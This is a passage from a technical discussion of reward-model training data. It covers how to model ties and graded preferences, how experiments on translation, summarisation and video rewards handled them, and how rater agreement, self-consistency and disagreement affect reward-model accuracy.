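An undecided rating narrows the predicted gap most when that gap is large, but a rater who is undecided on such a pair probably lacked the knowledge to judge or didn't read the texts. Suppose the reward model correctly places the right explanation of the lease clause 4 points above the wrong one. Under Rao-Kupper, one undecided rating narrows the gap as strongly as about 38 correct choices widen it, compared with about 27 for a 0.5 label and 11 for Davidson. A few careless raters can therefore seriously distort the predicted gaps on clear pairs, and removing their answers before training matters more than the choice among these three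 losses.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a related model with two steps for each feature, such as a job applicant's experience. The first step models whether the judge mentions a difference on that feature, which becomes more likely as the gap grows. The second models which text wins if the judge does mention one. Davidson's model has the same two steps, but here each feature has its own tendency to go unmentioned. For rewriting, collecting separate answers on formality and content would let a model represent two large differences that offset each other, which a model with a single overall gap could represent only as a tie. Arnaudo and colleagues used an AI rater, so it remains to be seen whether people leave features unmentioned in the same pattern.

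### Ordered categories

A developer can also treat the answers as points on a scale, from "B better" through "undecided" to "A better". The standard model for such data, the ordered logit, adds random error to the gap between the rewards of A and B and uses cut points to turn the result into an answer. With three answers and cut points at −α and α, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

The ordered model becomes more useful when raters also state their preference strength. Suppose "much better" begins at a perceived difference of 2, and the inner cut points stay at −0.347 and 0.347. At a gap of 0.752, the model predicts these answers from 100 raters:

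| Answer | Predicted number of raters |
|---|---|
| A much better | 22 |
| A slightly better | 38 |
| Undecided | 15 |
| B slightly better | 19 |
| B much better | 6 |

For every answer, the slope of the loss is the total predicted probability of answers more favourable to A than the given one, minus that of answers less favourable to A. Training on "A slightly better" therefore widens a small gap but narrows a large one. The loss for this answer is lowest at a gap of 1.17, halfway between its two cut points. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap without limit.

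This treatment assumes that an undecided rater falls between those who slightly prefer A and those who slightly prefer B. The answers "I don't know enough to judge" and "both unacceptable" don't belong on that scale. A form that offers them must record them separately from the middle grade, or the model will learn to treat them as a small difference between A and B.

### Tests on translation and summaries

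Chen and colleagues built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO. In their largest translation experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence. BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

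Chen and colleagues trained ordinary DPO twice, once on the clear pairs alone and once on the clear and tied pairs together, recording the higher-scoring version of each tied pair as the winner. They trained the two tie models on both kinds of pair, and set the tie parameters so that equally good outputs would tie half the time (θ = 3, and ν = 2 in the notation used above). For each method, the table gives the run with the highest BLEURT score or, if several runs scored equally, the one that stayed closest to the starting model. It omits one DPO run whose BLEURT score rose because its translations were three times as long as the references.

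| Training on Chinese to English | BLEURT | Distance from starting model (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the score. The tie models kept the score and moved less than half as far from the starting model. In DPO, a gap of 0 means that the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities is the same as before training. An undecided rating therefore trains the model to keep that ratio, even if the starting model was ten times as likely to write one output as the other.

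Staying close to the starting model is valuable if it prevents the system from exploiting flaws in the reward, but the smaller French experiment, with about 800 pairs of each kind, gives less support for that. The best Rao-Kupper run again had a slightly higher BLEURT score than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs (76.6 against 76.5), but all the Rao-Kupper systems wrote translations 5% to 60% longer than the references. On COMET, a second automatic measure, none scored above 86.1, while ordinary DPO reached 86.5 with or without the tied pairs. BLEURT had also supplied the training labels, and Chen and colleagues note that it can fail to penalise long, repetitive translations. For French, therefore, the claim that the tie models avoid a loss of quality holds only on BLEURT.

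For summaries of Reddit posts, Chen and colleagues had only forced choices, so they had to guess which pairs were close. They trained a DPO model on all the data and, for each post, marked the pair with the smallest reward gap as tied. This produced about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15.3% of the total. A reward model, PairRM, then compared each new system's summaries with 256 written by people.

At similar distances from the starting model (KL between 10 and 13), the new summaries won 63.7% of comparisons after ordinary DPO on clear pairs, 68.0% after Rao-Kupper and 67.6% after Davidson. When greater distances were allowed, the best result was 71.5%, for both Davidson and ordinary DPO on clear pairs. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and every system was trained with one random seed, so a 4-point advantage may be due to chance.

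Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained with ordinary DPO again. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones. The recorded choices in these pairs evidently contained little that was useful for training, which supports their method of identifying ties.

Chen and colleagues' clearest evidence against dropping ties comes from the trained models' gaps on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied translation pairs from another year's test set. After training on clear pairs alone, the gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 implies near-certainty about the winner. The standard deviation fell to 4.8 when tied pairs were added to ordinary DPO, and was 2.0 with Davidson and 1.3 with Rao-Kupper. When the Rao-Kupper formulas were used to classify the pairs, the model trained on clear pairs correctly identified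 33.1% of the ties and the Rao-Kupper model 71.7%. The Rao-Kupper model was less accurate on the clear pairs, at 74.5% against 87.1%.

All these ties are pairs with nearly equal automatic scores, so they match the first meaning of an undecided rating, that the two texts are equally good. The experiments can't show what would happen with raters who were torn, uninformed or careless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no substantial data with human-labelled ties.

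### Tests on chat answers

Liu, Ge and Zhu used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers, which has no tie option. They first used their formula to adjust each gap in the loss, to try to undo the shrinkage that forced choice causes. With θ = 5, a model with 160 million parameters correctly predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 53.3% for ordinary DPO.

This result is hard to interpret. The adjustment changes the size of a gap but never its sign, so it can't directly alter which of two answers a well-fitted model ranks higher. The gain must come from the course of training or from chance. The four accuracies reported for different values of θ are all consistent with a test of 240 pairs, and a 7-point difference would not be very surprising in a test of that size. The adjustment, as described, also seems to go the wrong way. It enlarges the gap before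 passing it to the loss, so a smaller gap between the actual scores is enough to fit the data, and the model ends up with gaps that have shrunk twice.

For their second experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to label ties in HH-RLHF. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers built smaller training sets with different shares of tied pairs. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each set twice, once with ordinary DPO, which used the original human choice as the winner, and once with a Rao-Kupper version of DPO. The language model that had not labelled the ties then judged the trained models' answers.

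The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and it did best when the training set contained only ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu take this as evidence that the tied pairs improved the reward model. But DPO normally starts with the trained model identical to the starting model, so every gap is 0. At that point an undecided rating has a slope of 0, so training only on ties changes nothing. The all-ties comparison was then effectively between an untrained model and one trained on arbitrary winners. This result shows that forcing a winner on close pairs can do harm, which is also a reason to drop them.

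### Ties that people labelled

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same prompt. The annotators chose A, B or a tie for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

Ties seem to have been very common. On the same group's benchmark, a random scorer reached 59% accuracy for motion when ties were counted and the threshold for declaring one was the most favourable possible. It could do this by calling every pair a tie if about 59% of the pairs were ties. By the same reasoning, about 47% of the judgments on visual quality and 37% of those on fit to the prompt were ties. Dropping ties would have discarded a large part of the annotators' work.

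Liu and colleagues trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss, using θ = 5 for the latter and otherwise identical settings. (Their printed formula for a win by A misplaces θ, so that A could never win with a probability above 0.2, but the formulas for a win by B and for a tie are correct.) They plotted the reward gaps on pairs held out from training. The Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs a sizeable gap, whereas the Rao-Kupper model placed them near 0 and kept large gaps for clear wins. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for translation, and here people had declared the ties. But a loss that pulls tied pairs to 0 would be expected to produce this pattern, and the plot doesn't show whether the videos improve as a result. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss, also with θ = 5, for another video reward model trained on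 human choices.

A tie button of this kind doesn't distinguish a pair of good videos from a pair of bad ones. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that the two cases need different treatment. Their annotators marked single videos as pass or fail, and the researchers built the pairs afterwards. A passing video beats a failing one, and two passing videos form a tie with the label 0.5. Two failing videos aren't paired, because one may be much worse than the other.

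Lian and colleagues use the ties to prevent over-optimisation. If a reward model trains only on pairs of one passing and one failing video, nothing limits the gap between the scores of two passing videos. The model may give a few of them extremely high scores for an irrelevant feature, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of that feature. A reward model for rewriting could likewise give extremely high scores to acceptable notices that open with "Please be advised".

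In their test, including the ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, which was 77.6% without them and 78.3% with them. The ties made more difference to the video generator trained on the rewards. Its motion score, which came from the reward model of Liu and colleagues, rose from −0.10 before training to 0.17 with the plain loss and 0.33 with the ties. A separate score for how realistic the people in the videos looked rose from 0.843 to 0.869 with the plain loss and 0.900 with the ties. Both scores are automatic, and the comparison gives only one result for each loss.

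A form for rating rewrites could collect similar information with "both good" and "both bad" buttons, as in the study of question rewriting. The developer would then use 0.5 for "both good" and leave "both bad" out of the pairwise loss. Copying the pass-or-fail labels directly would be riskier, because most of the 100 raters might pass both versions of the meeting notice. The tie built from those passes would pull the gap to zero, even though 60 of the raters prefer A and only 25 prefer B.

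## How far raters agree with one another and with themselves

In the examples so far, 100 raters judged a single pair of rewrites. Real projects rarely collect more than a handful of answers per pair, which is too few to estimate what share of people prefer A. A developer can still measure how often two raters give the same answer on pairs they both judged, and how often one rater repeats her answer when she judges the same pair again.

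### Measures of agreement

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of rewrites and answer A, B or "about the same".

| First rater's answer | Second rater: A | Second rater: about the same | Second rater: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| About the same | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which the two raters gave the same answer, here (40 + 8 + 22) / 100 = 70%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the second rater had ignored the texts but still answered A half the time, "about the same" a fifth of the time and B otherwise, she would have matched the first rater on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 38% of the pairs.

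Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, although A against B is more serious than A against "about the same". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. The common quadratic version gives a weight of 1 to ratings one step apart on the scale and 4 to ratings two steps apart. These raters are one step apart on 24 pairs and two steps apart on 6, so their weighted total is 48. The total expected by chance is 152, so weighted kappa is 1 − 48/152 = 0.68.

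Both kinds of kappa compare two raters who have judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters and with gaps in the data, as when each person judges only some of the pairs:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The chance figure comes from pooling all the raters' answers and pairing them at random. In the example, alpha is 0.52 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.69 in the interval version, which weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two answers.

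The intraclass correlation, which is meant for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. Scoring a choice of A as 1, "about the same" as 0 and B as −1 gives a correlation of 0.69 here. If a rater scores everything 10 points higher than her colleagues do, one version of the measure counts this as disagreement and another ignores it, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the version.

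Raters can agree on almost every item and still agree no more often than chance would predict. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, had two annotators check 400 situations for a benchmark of AI assistants. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, but they never rejected the same one, so they agreed on 391 of the 400, or 97.75%. Two people who say yes that often would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.010.

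Percentage agreement is high because nearly all the requests were fine, and kappa is low because the annotators did not pick out the same faulty ones. With so few rejections, kappa is very unstable, and one shared rejection would have raised it to 0.21. The same annotators also judged whether a stored preference should guide the assistant's answer. About half the situations called for a yes, so chance agreement was 50%, and their 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

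The agreement rate also depends on the unit counted. When the annotators marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable, they agreed on 87.7% of the individual replies but on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. On a form that asks several yes-or-no questions about each rewrite, agreement would likewise be higher on single questions than on the whole form.

These were judgments of quality, but preference pairs can produce equally confusing results. Suppose two raters compare a new system with an old one, each prefers the new one 90% of the time, and they agree on 86% of the pairs. The same choices give a kappa of 0.22 if the developer records them as "new" and "old", because chance agreement is 82%, but 0.72 if she records them as "left" and "right" with the sides randomised, because chance agreement is then 50%. For forced choices recorded by side, kappa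 is twice the agreement minus 1, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

### Ratings of rewrites

Most of the available agreement figures for rewriting come from raters who scored each rewrite instead of choosing between two. In *LENS*, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of scores from 0 to 100 for the overall quality of English simplifications. The older set covered simplifications from 24 sources, ranging from human writers to a baseline that scrambled some of the words, and had five raters per simplification and an interval alpha of 0.70. The 2022 set covered two human writers and four strong systems of the time, and had three raters per simplification and an alpha of 0.32.

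Maddela and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to simplifications by GPT-3.5 that were nearly as good as those by people. The sentences in the 2022 set were also about twice as long, which may have made them harder to judge. But alpha can fall even if raters are equally careful, because it measures their disagreement relative to how much the texts vary in quality. Alpha would drop from 0.70 to 0.32 if the raters' errors stayed the same size and the standard deviation of quality shrank to 45% of its old value. The standard deviation of the systems' average scores fell by about half, from 11.9 points to 6.2, so the narrower range of quality could explain most of the fall in alpha.

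Outputs of one good model probably vary even less in quality than those in the 2022 set, so a low alpha for preferences between them wouldn't show that the raters were careless.

Agreement also varies with the criterion. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) asked three native German speakers with expertise in simplification to score 360 simplifications from 0 to 100. Alpha was 0.78 for preserving meaning, 0.38 for fluency and 0.37 for simplicity. The experts may find it easier to see that a fact is missing than to decide how simple a sentence is. The range of quality probably contributed too, since more than half the simplifications received the top score for fluency, while the scores for meaning ranged widely and included a cluster at 0.

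The total score had an alpha of 0.75, which Korobeynikova and colleagues contrast with the 0.32 in LENS. The comparison favors the newer study because its researchers calculated the total from the separate scores, while the raters in LENS had to weigh everything themselves. In the newer study, if any criterion scored below 25, the total was the lowest score, so an obvious loss of meaning determined the total regardless of what the raters thought of the style.

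High agreement doesn't make the ratings right, either, because raters can share a mistaken idea of what makes a sentence simple. Korobeynikova and colleagues also had three language models score the simplifications. On simplicity, the models agreed with each other slightly better than the people did (the models' alpha was 0.41), but their average scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average human scores.

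*Translate or Simplify First* (Dahan, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that a language model had translated between English and French and also simplified. Annotators compared each output with its source, rating relative simplicity from −2 to 2 and the amounts of added and removed information from 0 to 5. Most outputs had two annotators. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.216 for relative simplicity, 0.192 for added information and 0.360 for removed information. The average rating for added information was between 1.00 and 1.28 for every method and collection of texts, so the outputs may have differed little on this measure, which can lower kappa.

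Although these annotators looked at two texts, they rated how far an output differed from its source, which isn't a choice between two rewrites. A rough conversion is possible if both quality and rating errors follow normal distributions. Two raters who each compared two randomly chosen outputs would then pick the same one with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the agreement statistic, treated as an intraclass correlation.

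| What the raters scored | Published agreement | Expected agreement in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| English, older set: overall quality | alpha 0.70 | 75% |
| English, 2022 set: overall quality | alpha 0.32 | 60% |
| German: meaning preserved | alpha 0.78 | 78% |
| German: fluency | alpha 0.38 | 62% |
| German: simplicity | alpha 0.37 | 62% |
| English and French: removed information | weighted kappa 0.360 | 62% |
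| English and French: relative simplicity | weighted kappa 0.216 | 57% |
| English and French: added information | weighted kappa 0.192 | 56% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement in real comparisons could be higher, because raters can compare the two texts directly, or lower, because two rewrites of the same source may be closer in quality than two random outputs. The experts in the German HF4ATS study, who chose between two rewrites, had alphas of 0.248 to 0.536, or roughly 62% to 77% agreement.

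### Better, same or worse

Percentage agreement on three-way comparisons combines two kinds of disagreement that matter differently for training. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups judge whether the first chat answer in each of 209 pairs was better than, the same as or worse than the second. The pairs covered topics such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of training, and the other was annotators hired from the general public.

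The groups gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs and opposite judgments on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group named a winner and the other answered "same", so about 85% of their disagreements were over whether the answers differed in quality. For better-or-worse judgments alone, Yan and colleagues report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite judgments. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs where only one group named a winner. When both groups named one, they chose the same answer about 92% of the time.

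Forcing raters to choose would have hidden this pattern, because some guesses would have looked like opposite preferences. The 92% agreement excludes pairs that at least one group found too close to call, so it isn't an estimate of agreement on all pairs.

Yan and colleagues then tested an AI rater on 85 examples, most of them chosen because the two human groups had disagreed on them. The AI rater agreed with the trained staff on 64% of the examples and with the public annotators on 44%. They present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between the human groups, but because of how the examples were chosen, the figures don't show whether the AI rater was less reliable than people.

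Researchers can also remove pairs that raters disagree on before using the data to train or test a reward model. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark of answers to questions about images. They hired experts at $250 an hour. Three experts judged whether each answer in a pair was correct, then said which was better or that the two were about equal. The researchers dropped a pair if all three comparisons differed or if most of the experts found the answers about equal.

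This filter is weak evidence that raters agree. If three raters picked among the three options at random, at least two would still name the same winner on 14 of every 27 pairs, or 52%. The surviving pairs therefore need further evidence of agreement, such as the share on which all three experts agreed. Asking about correctness separately is more informative, because it shows whether a preference was between two good answers, two bad ones, or one of each.

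### The same rater three days later

Raters can disagree with one another because their tastes differ, but that doesn't so easily explain why a rater would contradict herself on the same pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of raters' consistency with themselves. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked in the past, using a five-grade scale from "A much better" to "B much better". One of the answers drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier ratings.

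The ten raters preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 repeats (68.0%). They did so in 34 of 46 repeats (73.9%) when they had first called the answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". It's plausible that stronger preferences are more stable, but a difference this large could arise by chance in about one study in six. The 95% range for the overall figure is roughly 57% to 79%, and it should be somewhat wider because so few people supplied the answers.

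The researchers responded by excluding ties and all "slightly better" judgments from the reward model's training and test data, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the model was not trained on small differences, and its test accuracy of 72.8% applies only to strong preferences.

### From repeat agreement to a limit on accuracy

A simple model can turn repeat agreement into a limit on the accuracy of a reward model. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference on each pair, but each time she answers, there's a probability e that she names the wrong side. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

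repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e = 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the figure in the memory study. A reward model that predicted her preference correctly on every pair would match a single recorded answer only 80% of the time, because 20% of recorded answers are errors.

| First judgment | Repeat agreement | Flip rate e | Highest accuracy against single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 85% |
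| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 71% |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 80% |

By this calculation, the labels limit a reward model's accuracy to about 85%. This is higher than the raters' own consistency of 73.9% because a repeat can fail to match if either answer is wrong, whereas a correct prediction fails to match only if the one recorded answer is wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the raters' consistency, which makes the model sound closer to the limit than it is.

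The flip rate probably isn't the same for every pair, as the difference between strong and slight preferences suggests. If it varies, the limit is below 80%. In the extreme case, the rater never changes her mind on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random, with equal probability, on the other 64%. She then repeats her answer 36% + 32% = 68% of the time, and no model could predict more than 68% of her single answers. With flip rates between 0 and 0.5, repeat agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any limit from 68% to 80%.

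The labels may also not be independent. A rater who remembers her label from three days earlier may repeat it even if it was a guess, which makes her labels look more predictable than they are. Habit can also make a rater consistent. If she always picks the longer answer without reading, a reward model can learn to predict her labels perfectly without learning anything about quality.

Some failures to repeat may not have been flips. The second session presumably offered "about the same" again, and the published counts don't distinguish ties from reversals. If half of the 24 failures were ties, 63 repeats picked a winner and 51 of those (81%) matched the first answer. The flip rate for decided answers would then be about 11% and the limit 89%. A rater may also have changed her mind within three days, in which case both labels were right when she gave them.

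The calculation still helps interpret disagreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes who each flip 20% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs. If different raters also agree on about 68%, the developer has no evidence that their tastes differ. If they agree much less often than each rater repeats herself, they probably want different things or understand the instructions differently.

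Measuring self-consistency well takes more repeats than the memory study had. To estimate a rate near 68% to within 3 percentage points, a project needs about 930 repeated comparisons, ideally from many raters, with the two sides swapped half the time. In a project with 20,000 comparisons, that would add less than 5% to the work.

### Whether there is a preference to repeat

Under the flip model, a rater has a preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have one. They draw on decades of survey research to point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people's answers on political issues changed almost at random from one interview to the next. People may also form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever the question brings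 to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked two collections of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, for signs that individual annotators score inconsistently. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

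The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistent cases with identical text by their likely cause. They attributed 57% to the annotator having no real preference and 32% to a preference made up on the spot. These shares are hard to check because the researchers relied partly on the content to decide the cause. They treated inconsistent scores for a routine greeting as a sign that the annotator had no preference, and inconsistent scores for a controversial answer as a sign that she had several considerations in mind. The type of content was therefore bound to predict the cause they assigned. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent answers, so they can't show how often people lack a preference.

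In the PluriHarms data, annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same annotator's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical terms. The wording may have shaped her judgment, or she may not have understood one of the requests.

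Removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise around a shared view. A simpler explanation may be that high ratings make annotators look consistent, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing people also leaves fewer votes on each request, and some majorities will change for that reason alone. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

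These results concern scores for single items, many of them about values. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task, and that many judgments of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Most people can probably say with some confidence whether a meeting notice should include the reason for the change. But a rater might have no preference between "please be advised" and "please note" until she has to choose.

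Repeated judgments can't show whether raters interpret a criterion the same way. One rater may take "more formal" to mean "without contractions", while another takes it to mean "impersonal". Both could repeat their own answers perfectly and still disagree with each other on many pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or checking statistically whether different groups of raters use the criteria differently.

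### What raters read before they choose

A rater can also be unreliable because she hasn't read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read pairs of chat answers as they judged them. The text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three raters judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and each rater judged 10 pairs.

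In 54% of trials, raters went back to at least one part of the text after moving on to another. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the one they rejected in 25.4%, and the user's prompt in 26.1%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% returned last to the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. They were especially likely to skip the later parts of the answers.

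Both habits would be a concern in rewriting, where the prompt includes the source text. A rater who reads the source only once, or who skips the end of a rewrite, may not notice that a detail is missing. The share of raters who check the source may differ in rewriting, though, because fidelity is explicitly part of the task. The blurred display also made rereading harder than usual, so people may look back more often on an ordinary screen.

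Raters who reread the answers tended to agree more with the others, but agreement was lower when raters read for longer or moved more between the parts. These findings seem to conflict, because rereading adds to both time and movement. Perhaps raters look back once when they are being careful and go back and forth many times when the pair is difficult. The study observed raters without assigning them to different ways of reading, so it can't show that telling people to reread would improve their labels. Discarding slow answers because they go with disagreement might remove the hardest pairs and leave the careless answers in place.

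### How many raters a pair needs

If raters are trying to estimate the same quality, averaging their scores cancels out some of their errors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average from the reliability ρ of a single rater:

reliability of the average of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the 2022 simplifications in LENS, where ρ is about 0.32, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.59. Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes nine raters. The number needed varies with the study and the quality being rated. In the German study, it is two for meaning preservation, where alpha was 0.78, and seven for simplicity. In the English and French study, it is 15 for relative simplicity.

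A similar calculation works for forced choices if all raters share the same preference and flip independently. With a flip rate of 20%, the majority of three raters picks the preferred rewrite 90% of the time, and the majority of nine picks it 98% of the time. With the 29% rate for slight preferences, the figures are 79% and 91%. Extra raters therefore help most on close pairs, and assigning every pair the same number of raters spends much of the budget on pairs that two or three people could have settled.

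Extra ratings also leave less of the budget for new pairs. The money that pays for nine ratings on each of 1,000 pairs could instead pay for one rating on each of 9,000, which would expose the reward model to many more texts. As a compromise, a developer can assign one rater to most pairs and several to a random sample, then use the sample to estimate the flip rate and, if necessary, train with a loss that corrects for it. Multiple raters are easier to justify for the test set, because errors there make a good reward model look worse than it is.

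None of these formulas works if the raters want different things. If half the raters in an office prefer formality and half prefer completeness, adding more raters will only bring the measured split closer to 50%.

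## Whether disagreement is error or difference

When raters disagree about which of two rewrites is better, one rater may have made a mistake, the raters may have read the instruction differently, or they may want different things. Collecting more votes helps only when the cause is a mistake.

### Three causes of a split vote

Suppose the source text is "The lift will be out of service on Monday, so please use the stairs at the east entrance" and the instruction is "shorten". One rewrite is "No lift on Monday. Use the east stairs." The other is "Lift out on Monday. Please take the west stairs." Two raters choose the first. A third chooses the second because it is politer, and doesn't notice that it sends people to the wrong stairs. Her choice is a mistake, and she would probably change it if someone pointed out the wrong stairs.

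Suppose the instruction is "simplify" and the source is "Take one tablet twice daily with food to reduce gastric irritation." One rewrite is "Take one tablet two times a day. Eat something with it so that it doesn't upset your stomach." The other is "Take one tablet twice daily with food." A rater who takes "simplify" to mean plainer words picks the first, and one who takes it to mean fewer details picks the second. The instruction allows both readings, so neither rater has misread it.

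People who agree about the instruction can still disagree about the meeting notice because their needs differ. They may all say that rewrite A is more formal and that only rewrite B gives the reason. Ana's teammates still want the reason, while a client who only has to turn up on the right day may prefer a notice without it.

A developer can look for several signs of each cause:

| Check | Mistake | Instruction with several readings | Difference in taste or need |
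|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rater the same pair again | She often switches | She usually repeats her answer | She usually repeats her answer |
| Ask for her reason | It doesn't fit the texts, or she withdraws it after a second look | Raters explain the instruction differently | Raters describe the texts alike but value different things |
| Clarify the instruction | The split remains | The split mostly disappears | The split remains |
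| Compare groups of raters | Dissenters are scattered, unless one group lacks some knowledge | The split may follow professional habits | The split often follows who will use the text |

Each check can mislead on its own. A rater who doesn't know a legal phrase will make the same mistake every time. Clarifying the instruction can hide differences in what people need. If the developer adds "keep the reason", nearly everyone will choose B, including people who would rather receive A.

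Repeat judgments are the easiest of these checks to quantify. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, and the developer asks them all again after they have forgotten their answers.

| What produced the split | How many of the 40 switch to A |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks the wrong one 40% of the time | 24 |
| Two-thirds prefer A, one-third prefer B, and everyone slips 20% of the time | 16 |
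| 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B, and nobody slips | 0 |

The first vote is the same in all three cases, so only the second can tell them apart.

The German simplification study allows a rough version of this test on rewrites. If two raters share the same preferences and only slip at random, their expected kappa is the square root of the product of each rater's kappa with their own repeated answers. For the study's four experts, this gives an average of about 0.55. Their actual agreement was lower for every model's outputs, in one case by more than half, so random slips probably don't explain all of their disagreement. But there were only four experts, and only two saw the source text. They may also have remembered some of their first answers, or slipped on different pairs.

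### The argument that disagreement is noise

The usual argument for taking a majority vote assumes that one of the two rewrites is better, that each rater is right more often than wrong about which one it is, and that different raters' errors are independent. If so, a majority of enough raters will almost certainly pick the better rewrite. The reasoning is valid, and Condorcet proved a version of it for juries in 1785. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes similar assumptions behind ordinary preference training, namely that people have preferences, that the rating task captures them, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal.

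The premise that one output is better is plausible for some criteria. When the instruction is to correct a birth date, a rewrite with the right date is better than one with the wrong date. The premise is much less plausible for "simplify", because either rewrite of the tablet instructions can be better, depending on how a rater interprets the word.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that many prompts have several valid answers. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not, with three answers per prompt and three participants judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A method that keeps only the top answer would discard the others. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent,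 or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written justifications that Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence, because some of them give coherent local or practical reasons for accepting an answer that didn't come first. Even so, two acceptable answers need not be equally good, so a defender of the noise argument can agree that both versions of the meeting notice are acceptable and still hold that one is better.

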